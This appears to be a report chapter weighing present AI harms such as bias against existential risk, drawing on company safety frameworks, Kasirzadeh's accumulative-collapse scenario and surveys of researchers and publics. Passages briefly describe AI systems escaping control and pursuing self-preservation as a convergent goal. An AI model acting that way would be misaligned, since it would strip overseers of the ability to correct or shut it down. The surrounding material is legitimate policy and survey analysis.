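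Counts of papers don't show which research reaches legislators. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compares research on the moral status of robots with research on biased algorithms. The two fields produced similar numbers of publications but differed substantially in funding and policy influence, though this difference does not show that one displaced the other.

### What companies gain

The critics' best case doesn't depend on the public forgetting about bias. It depends on who decides what counts as a safety problem.

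Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue in an AlgorithmWatch paper that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to discuss. They reason that if AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Either way, the company loses nothing in the near term, whereas a rule against chatbots that manipulate their users could reduce its revenue next year. The paper also describes how ideas reach legislators through staff. In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

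Company safety frameworks strengthen the argument. In these documents, developers state which abilities in a new model would require them to add safeguards or withhold it. Silva and Oduro find that the frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no such trigger for discrimination. A model could therefore disadvantage Black job applicants on a large scale without triggering any safeguards in a typical framework. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Under Nvidia's framework, an ethics committee reviews "unlawful discrimination at scale".

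*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if "safety" comes to mean only preventing future catastrophes, politicians will leave experts on present harms out of their deliberations, and developers will be able to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. The headline experiments can't rule this out, because a company could benefit from the narrower meaning even if every voter still cared about bias.

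It is harder to show that talk of extinction helps companies avoid regulation. Swoboda and colleagues note that frightening politicians is a risky way to do so, since it may lead them to regulate more. By 2026 the commentator for RUSI was accusing company heads of playing down extinction to avoid regulation. If companies can resist rules by either stressing the danger or dismissing it, their resistance probably has more to do with money than with either message. The critics' case is strongest for the narrower claim that companies should not decide which harms count as safety problems.

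### Where the two overlap

So far the two kinds of harm have appeared as rivals. On some views, work on one is also work on the other.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the familiar *decisive* path, a superintelligence causes one sudden disaster. On the *accumulative* path, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't withstand a shock it would once have survived.

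Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and governments can't coordinate a response because people no longer trust them or each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover. The scenario doesn't involve superintelligence, and people working on present harms already study most of the problems that lead to the collapse.

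One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. Connectedness explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms, which Kasirzadeh treats as a reason to build better monitoring. Kasirzadeh does not estimate the scenario's probability.

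If the accumulative path is a serious possibility, reducing some present harms also makes an existential catastrophe less likely, so the same funding serves both goals. But Kasirzadeh accepts that not all present harms have existential implications, and a chatbot's mistakes about local candidates in one German region probably have none. Valuing present-harm work only as protection against collapse would also ignore much of what its supporters care about, such as the rights of a person denied a loan by a biased system.

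Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, give a different argument for dealing with both kinds of risk. They observe that companies routinely manage different kinds of risk together. The managers of a chemical firm have to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its carbon-heavy business may not survive, and sensible managers don't treat these as competing opinions.

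Sætra and Danaher would place each AI risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. They tentatively put runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. Under two principles from risk management, effort should then be proportionate to the level of each risk, and the responses should fit together. An organisation can also acknowledge a risk and decide to tolerate it for now.

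They expect some critics to refuse. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms, and Gebru has linked their ideas to eugenics. People who see the whole subject as a cover for power are unlikely to fill in a grid.

The grid has a more basic limitation. Both sides can place their risks on it, but deciding what effort is proportionate requires judging how much a near-certain injustice weighs against an unlikely extinction, and the two sides disagree about that. Sætra and Danaher recognise that if attention really is scarce, people will have to argue over which risks to tolerate.

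Some measures can avoid some of that argument by serving both camps. Roytburg and Miller pair the ethics camp's work on transparency with the safety camp's work on interpretability, since both try to make a model's decisions understandable. They also pair accountability with methods for supervising very capable systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of published research, found a large body of safety work on practical problems with current systems. Independent audits could also serve both camps if inspectors checked the same model for biased decisions and for help with weapons.

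However, a method that could help with both present and catastrophic harms won't necessarily be used for both. Silva and Oduro found that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in even a single sentence. A technique for looking inside a model may help detect discrimination, but only if somebody spends time using it for that.

### Where a trade-off remains

Competition is most direct when a resource is fixed and no single measure covers both risks. A foundation with one fellowship left has to choose between someone who studies biased loan decisions and someone who studies how AI might help make a pathogen. Engineers working on a single model face similar choices. Swoboda and colleagues mention removing biased and toxic material from training data, which is worthwhile if the concern is bias but may do nothing to stop a more advanced system from escaping control.

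Laws create trade-offs by covering some AI systems and not others. When Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as disruptive as the large ones it targeted. If a regulator has 20 inspectors and the law requires them all to inspect the developers of the largest models, none will examine a biased hiring tool that runs on a small one.

The moral view that extinction is categorically more important than present harms can turn limited competition between work on near-term and long-term risks into a complete conflict. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp think the two kinds of work could inform each other, but only until people adopt that view. Anyone who does will see every researcher on present harms as a loss to work on extinction, however well funded that work already is.

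In the hardest cases, a measure against one harm makes another worse. Several of the papers in Silva and Oduro's count found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave well, harmed speakers of African American English. Loosening a filter to protect those speakers might let through more toxic language.

Control over advanced AI raises the same problem on a larger scale. To prevent decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. But surveillance and concentrated power are among the disruptions that lead to collapse in the 2040 scenario. Officials designing such a system would have to decide how much more power over citizens and companies to accept in return for a lower chance of losing control of AI.

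## What surveys of worry show about researchers, users and publics

When AI harms compete for money or staff, many people look for guidance in surveys of what worries researchers, users or the public. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they reported that only 3% "prioritise" existential risks, although they hadn't asked about priorities.

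A *stated concern* is what a person says worries them, as distinct from what they think is likely or want done. A mother may worry most about her son's attachment to a chatbot, think a cyberattack on the power grid is more likely, and want the government to tackle fraud first. Surveys that ask experts for probabilities don't measure worry. Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure it either when they asked people to rate how likely and how significant AI's harms would be.

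### How the question shapes the answer

The same public can look calm or alarmed about AI depending on the survey method. Pollsters can let people write down whatever comes to mind, ask them to tick items on a list, or name each harm in turn and ask how worried they are about it.

In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the adult population, it estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. In 2023 the polling company YouGov had instead let people pick up to three threats from a list, and about 17% picked AI.

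YouGov's respondents mostly picked two threats from a list, while nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents wrote in three. That should have made YouGov's percentages lower. Its figure for climate change was lower (38%), but its figure for AI was higher. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list. If so, the YouGov figure overstates how much AI is on people's minds. Rethink Priorities also suggests that people may think of AI but leave it out for fear of looking silly, in which case the free-text figure misses a fear they really have.

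Surveys find much more worry when people rate each harm separately, because they don't have to choose between harms. In a 2026 survey by Anthropic, 64% of Americans said they were worried that AI would displace jobs. The Pew Research Center (2025) had surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 and asked for reasons in their own words. In its report *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high. This group most often cited the erosion of human abilities and relationships (27%), followed by less accurate information (18%), doubts about people's ability to control AI (17%) and crime or other malicious use (11%). New Space Economy (2025) adds that 9% of the group named job losses, or about 5% of all adults. Worry about jobs may have grown between the two surveys, but the different questions probably explain most of the gap between 5% and 64%.

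People also have different things in mind when a pollster says "AI". In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology they thought of first. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. Two people who say they are worried about AI may therefore be worried about very different technologies.

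### What most worries AI researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues, of University College London, think theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They collected the names of people who had posted AI papers to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and they analysed 4,260 responses.

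The survey's reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started it. Only 5.3% of the people invited finished it, and the analysed responses came from 4.3%. The survey team expects that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply, though no one knows whether this raised or lowered the level of alarm in the replies.

Most respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry or the public sector. They were mostly men (81%), and 71% of all respondents had doctorates. A quarter worked in the United States, 29% in the European Union, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. The survey was only in English, which may have kept the Chinese share low.

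In all, 3,718 people wrote about the one thing that worried them most. The table shows the categories most relevant to the dispute over priorities.

| What the answer was about | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
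| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment (people losing agency or meaning) | 1.0% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology and worry about how people will use it. The low figure for existential risk supports this conclusion, but the figure for bias, a standard example of a present harm, is only about one percentage point higher. The answers are also old for this field, since researchers gave them more than two years before Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Axios described the leaps in AI's autonomy.

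### How coding changes the result

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports percentages based on 3,718 written answers sorted into 51 categories. One researcher sorted the first tenth by hand, and the team then revised the categories. Each answer could count under as many as three. The main coder, Karanam, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and the team did not report how often two people working separately would have coded an answer the same way.

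The figure for existential risk depends heavily on these decisions, because the coders counted alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment as separate categories. Adding all four categories gives 10.4%, almost the same as malicious use. That is the maximum combined share, because an answer such as "rogue AI escapes our control and kills everyone" could count under two of them. With as much overlap as possible, the share would be only 4.0%. Karanam mentions that more people worried about alignment or control than the 3% counted under existential risk, but the paper's abstract gives only the 3%.

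O'Donovan and colleagues combined the categories for how people use AI, but not those for advanced AI. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and the team reports that nearly 25% of answers fell under at least one of them. If the categories for advanced AI overlapped to a similar degree, slightly under 10% of researchers named something in that group. Combining only the use categories makes worries about use look even more dominant than they were.

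Still, 10.4% isn't the share of researchers who most fear a catastrophe. Under alignment and control, the paper quotes someone worried about "making increasingly high-stakes decisions using AI" that may not share our interests, which could describe a bank's lending software. Its example for advanced AI is a person who merely found artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the most interesting one". Other categories will also include some catastrophic fears. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to start a pandemic would probably count under malicious use. Karanam notes that few people who mentioned misuse described a specific case, so nobody can separate those who feared mass killing from those who feared fake reviews.

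The same researchers also ticked items on a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, which O'Donovan and colleagues took from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. Researchers and the UK public had the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers could tick a harm that worried them only slightly, but when they wrote in their own words the one thing that worried them most, only 4.0% mentioned privacy, 1.1% training data and 1.2% security.

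The two groups agreed much less about whether AI is worth its risks. Among the UK public, 28% thought the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. More than a third of the public but fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI would do nothing good for people's lives. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, though researchers based in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest.

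### Companies, universities and safety specialists

Few surveys compare AI researchers in companies with those in universities. O'Donovan and colleagues found only modest differences between them. Hype was the main worry of 7% of company researchers and 4% of university researchers, while jobs were the main worry of 9% and 7%, respectively. Almost no company researchers named the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers. The gaps on hype and the environment are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the paper reports no significance test for the gap on jobs. Company researchers were also more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Karanam reports a figure of about 3% for existential risk in both groups.

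Researchers' main worries varied more with their expectations about AI than with who employed them. Among those who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% among those who disagreed. Researchers' disagreement over what to worry about is therefore partly a disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked whether unfamiliarity with safety research could also explain a lack of concern. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated how well they knew several ideas from safety research, and how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly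 agree).

| Average agreement (1–5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. People who knew this idea better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this idea well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly,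 compared with 41% of everyone else.

Field suggests that sceptics may not know the research. The evidence fits the reverse explanation equally well, since people who are already worried have a reason to read about safety and learn its vocabulary. An experiment in the same survey gives Field's explanation little support. Each participant read a short, randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news story about AI, and none of the passages clearly changed opinions. A few minutes' reading can't replace years of study, though, and the sample was small, with only about ten safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

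In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is compatible with the 3.4% in the London survey, because a person can think a danger deserves concern without worrying about it more than anything else. Field's survey also found that 43% called catastrophic risks overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Supporters of either camp could accurately quote whichever number suited them.

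### Users and non-users

Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 49% of US adults used chatbots. Most polls either combine users with non-users or ask only users, and few compare the two groups' worries.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* is by far the largest of these studies. In December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to an interview about their hopes and concerns. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. AI Scroll's *What 81,000 People Want from AI* reports that unreliable answers were the most common concern (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%), and that 6.7% raised existential risk.

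O'Donovan and colleagues' researchers had to name one thing, while Claude's users could name several, so the users' 6.7% can't be compared directly with the researchers' share, which was about half that. According to State of AI, users averaged 2.3 concerns each, so existential risk made up about 3% of all the concerns they raised. State of AI also notes that the company's own model conducted the interviews and coded the answers. Users might hesitate to criticise a product while talking to it, and the study leaves out anyone whose worries had kept them from opening an account.

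The main reason Americans give for not using chatbots is lack of interest, but many also cite concerns about privacy and inaccurate answers. OraCore's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy* reports that in Anthropic's survey of Americans, daily users were less worried than others about losing jobs to AI and about depending on it. Using AI may reduce worry, or less worried people may be more willing to use it.

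The generations that use AI most aren't the most relaxed about it, whatever effect daily use has on a person's worries. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 50 were twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. Yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

### The wider public

In June 2026, 52% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure.

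*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a very similar figure from a survey of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, also asked what the government's priorities should be. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, about as many said the same of protecting workers, and roughly half said the same of promoting innovation.

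The poll asked about priorities but did not require respondents to rank the items. A person could call every item extremely important, and many must have done so for both human control and jobs. The poll would not help an official who could fund only one of these choose between them.

Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In its first survey, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a second survey, in which people explained their answers in writing. Of those who disagreed, 36% thought other problems mattered more, often climate change, 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it was not a threat yet. Some people gave more than one of these reasons.

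In this sample, 31.2% disagreed with the statement, so those who disagreed because they put other problems first were only about 11% of everyone surveyed. The statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war probably prompted some of their answers. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Somebody can reject that comparison and still want strict rules for AI. Several of those who denied that AI would cause extinction said they worried about its other effects, such as governments using it against their own people.

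The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI's risks, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last.

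This method compares the messages with each other but does not measure how well any of them works. The order could have been the same if everyone had been willing to protest over all 18, or over none. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and without it the theme would have scored zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme mattered more than the wording, and the low scores for existential risk across age groups and political groups support this view.

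How concerned people are about a risk is also different from how well messages about it mobilise them. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In the Foundation's own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about jobs, yet messages about jobs did much better than messages about extinction. The researchers think this is partly because people are reluctant to think about death and find it hard to relate to dangers they have never experienced. They take the existential danger seriously themselves, and recommend talking about jobs and children because they expect this to build support for rules that would also reduce AI's other risks.

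### What officials can learn from worry

Worry affects which policies a government can carry out. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when voters pay little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely decide the policy. In the Foundation's five-country survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A minister who wanted strict rules on AI might therefore do better to present them as a way to protect jobs, even if the minister wanted them for another reason.

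Polls can also show where resistance is likely. AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI and the protection of workers. The parties differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. A bill on human control may therefore divide Congress less than one on data centres' emissions. It would still have to overcome public distrust, since Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

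Some answers probably reflect harms people have experienced. Among the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias. Claude's users, who see its mistakes in their own work, mentioned unreliability more than anything else, while only 4.0% of the researchers chose AI's performance as their main worry. A regulator could use such differences to decide where to look for harms that official statistics miss, but they are a poor guide to harms nobody has experienced yet. No one has experienced a permanent loss of control over superintelligence, so a lack of worry about it is little evidence of how bad or how likely it would be.

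None of these pollsters asked what people would lose by waiting. Someone could reasonably worry equally about risks B and C in the worked example, although a year's delay does harm only in B's case. The Americans who rejected the extinction statement because AI was not yet a threat were considering when AI might become dangerous, not how early people would have to start work to prevent it.

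## What expert estimates of severity show, and the value judgements inside them

An estimate states a belief about the world and can be wrong, whereas a researcher who worries more about job losses than about extinction hasn't made a prediction that later events could disprove. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, also a computer scientist, puts it at effectively zero, so at least one of them is badly mistaken.

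Expert estimates of how likely and how bad each AI harm would be seem a better basis for priorities than worries, but ranking harms by them still requires a value judgement. To put deaths, lost money and lost freedoms into one ranking, somebody has to decide how much of one is as bad as a given amount of another, and no fact about AI settles that.

### The Delphi study of 2026

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Nearly half of those who gave an employer worked at universities, and only nine worked at leading AI companies.

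Experts rated the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

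One expert who rated discrimination put 70 points on "substantial" harm and 30 on "severe" harm under business as usual. These are levels 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the answer has a mean severity of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3, and a 0% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues averaged the raters' answers for each risk.

A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably large damage to something like democracy or privacy. Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one by 2030. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could let an AI system cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems.

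| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

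A chance of 17% or 18% falls within all five intervals, so the study gives little support for any particular order among the five. The intervals show only how much the averages might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. They don't account for the possibility that those experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

Different people rated different risks, with 163 rating transparency and 34 rating environmental harm, so a risk may rank higher because its specialists are more easily alarmed. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially concerned about the risks they work on, and that worried people may be more likely to join such a panel.

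### One set of answers, several rankings

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a website for the study's data, lets readers sort the risks by chance of catastrophe, mean severity or the effect of mitigation, and the order changes with each choice. Sorting by chance of catastrophe puts competitive dynamics behind power centralization. AI misalignment isn't in the table, but mitigations cut its chance of catastrophe by eight percentage points to 9%, so the chance without them was about 17%. That is higher than for false information and roughly level with competitive dynamics.

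The mean severity reported by Saeri and colleagues includes the probability of each level of harm, so it differs from severity in the usual sense of how bad a harm is if it happens. It also differs from expected harm, because it treats the step from level 4 to level 5 as no bigger than the step from 1 to 2. Suppose an expert gives another risk a 50% chance of being negligible and a 50% chance of killing more than a million people. That risk's mean severity is only 3.0, below the 3.3 from the expert who rated discrimination. But it carries more than 500,000 expected deaths, while the answer on discrimination implies at most about 300,000, and that assumes every "severe" outcome killed the full million that this level allows.

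Mitigation changes the order again. It lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points for both competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities. Because competitive dynamics starts lower, this is a 58% reduction, compared with 44% for dangerous capabilities. After mitigation, five risks still have more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Two of them, environmental harm and "inequality and unemployment", weren't among the five with the highest mean severity.

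Saeri and colleagues warn that they can't separate tractability from two other explanations for these falls: mitigation may already be under way for some risks, and risks that start high have further to fall. They deliberately kept their description of the mitigations brief, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. They also didn't ask which measures would work, what those measures would cost or how tractable each risk is.

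The experts also did not estimate how much harm delaying mitigation would cause. To do so, they would have needed a third scenario in which the same mitigations began a year later.

The experts also chose up to three risks that they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030, this time from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation (22.1%). If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so the top risk received only about twice what chance would give it. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this ranking and 20th by mean severity.

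Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may have come to mind more easily, or that the experts cared about something the severity scale left out. If the second explanation is right, the experts were partly disagreeing with the value judgements built into the scale.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, and an outcome can reach a given level through any of them. A catastrophe can be a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so the two thresholds equate one death with a loss of $100,000.

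Governments use a much higher figure, the *value of a statistical life*, which is the sum of money equivalent to preventing one death. Economists infer it from choices that trade money against small risks of death, such as whether to buy safer products or take dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for analyses that use 2025 as their base year.

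At $14.2 million each, a million deaths are equivalent to $14.2 trillion, or 142 times the study's financial threshold. Going the other way, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths. The rate is also inconsistent between levels:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | The deaths at $14.2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 | $1 million–$100 million | $14.2 million–$1.4 billion |
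| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million–$10 billion | Up to $14.2 trillion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more | More than $14.2 trillion |

The upper limits equate one death with about $1 million for substantial harm and $10,000 for severe harm. A risk that mainly costs money can therefore rank above one that mainly kills, even if it does much less damage. Suppose AI-enabled fraud costs $120 billion and a pathogen designed with AI kills 500,000 people. On this scale the fraud is catastrophic and the pandemic is only severe, although the deaths are equivalent to $7.1 trillion.

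This could have affected the study's results. Saeri and colleagues say that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, perhaps because money was easier to quantify. The averages don't show how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities reflects mass death and how much reflects expensive damage. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, or $10,000 a death. The team raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. After that change, no severity level covered a loss of $50 billion.

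Saeri and colleagues needed some common scale, and they state that its thresholds may not be equivalent. The American figure isn't a neutral standard for the whole world either, since people with lower incomes can pay less for safety. But a figure for poorer countries would have to be 1/142 of the American one to match the scale.

Officials also disagree about whose deaths should count for more. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value a child's statistical life at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million. It withdrew the policy in February 2026. Evidence about how many children a product might kill could not have settled whether a child's life should be valued more than an adult's.

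Other forecasters have equated deaths with money at very different rates. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median expert put it at 62% by 2050. Those thresholds imply $2 billion a death, 20,000 times the rate in the Delphi study. The two groups were therefore estimating different kinds of disaster, which a reader who saw only the headlines might miss.

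### What the scale leaves out

The top severity level has no upper limit. For physical harm, it covers more than a million deaths "or existential threat to humanity", so an expert would give the same rating to a pandemic that killed two million people and to one that killed everybody. Those who put extinction first think the difference between these outcomes matters more than almost anything else, and the ratings can't show it. Someone with the opposite view could object that five years is long enough for a catastrophe to happen but too short to show the full effects of discrimination over a generation.

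Some of the equivalences involve harms that are hard to weigh against each other. The top severity level includes both a million deaths and a permanent worldwide authoritarian regime. Saeri and colleagues suggest that such a regime may be as severe as more than 100 million deaths. If they had given it a higher level of its own, power centralization might have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks, even if no expert had become more pessimistic about politics.

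The scale includes no harm to animals or AI systems. The experts rated "AI welfare", the possible mistreatment of AI that can suffer, but the scale's ten kinds of harm did not properly cover it. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low rating to mean that it is unimportant.

Experts also have to judge what to compare AI with. One expert, rating "unequal performance across groups", asked whether to count all the harm that biased systems do or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without AI. If a lender replaces a prejudiced manager with a slightly less biased program, every unfair refusal is an AI harm under the first method, but the change is an improvement under the second. The same expert asked whether one company's gains should cancel another's losses.

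Finally, an estimate of severity doesn't show how much risk is acceptable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", and cites American guidelines on dam safety as support. Most people would probably agree if the catastrophe killed a million people. But a 10% chance of losing $100 billion may be worth accepting for a technology with large benefits, and the study didn't ask about benefits.

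### Where the 5% figure comes from

A better-known estimate is that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction. It comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a survey that Katja Grace led for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, in autumn 2023. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Each received one of three versions of the question.

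| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers are inconsistent as a set. Extinction from losing control of advanced AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances of any kind, but its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the numbers.

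The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. The Delphi study reports means, so its 21.5% is pulled up by the most alarmed experts and is not directly comparable with the 5%, which is a median. The two surveys also asked about different outcomes over different periods.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several researchers' criticisms of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the danger of extinction for granted. Tim van Erven answered and later regretted it, since the survey didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell pointed out that the six venues did not include the leading conferences on AI ethics, where many specialists in present harms publish. Others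 noted that groups linked to effective altruism had helped fund AI Impacts.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to the concern that the result is skewed because worried people were more likely to reply. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the team paid people to take part, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI.

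That last finding is good evidence that committed campaigners didn't create the 5%. It also supports a different criticism from Dietterich, who doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject can't have done so, and their median on this question was the same as the median for all respondents.

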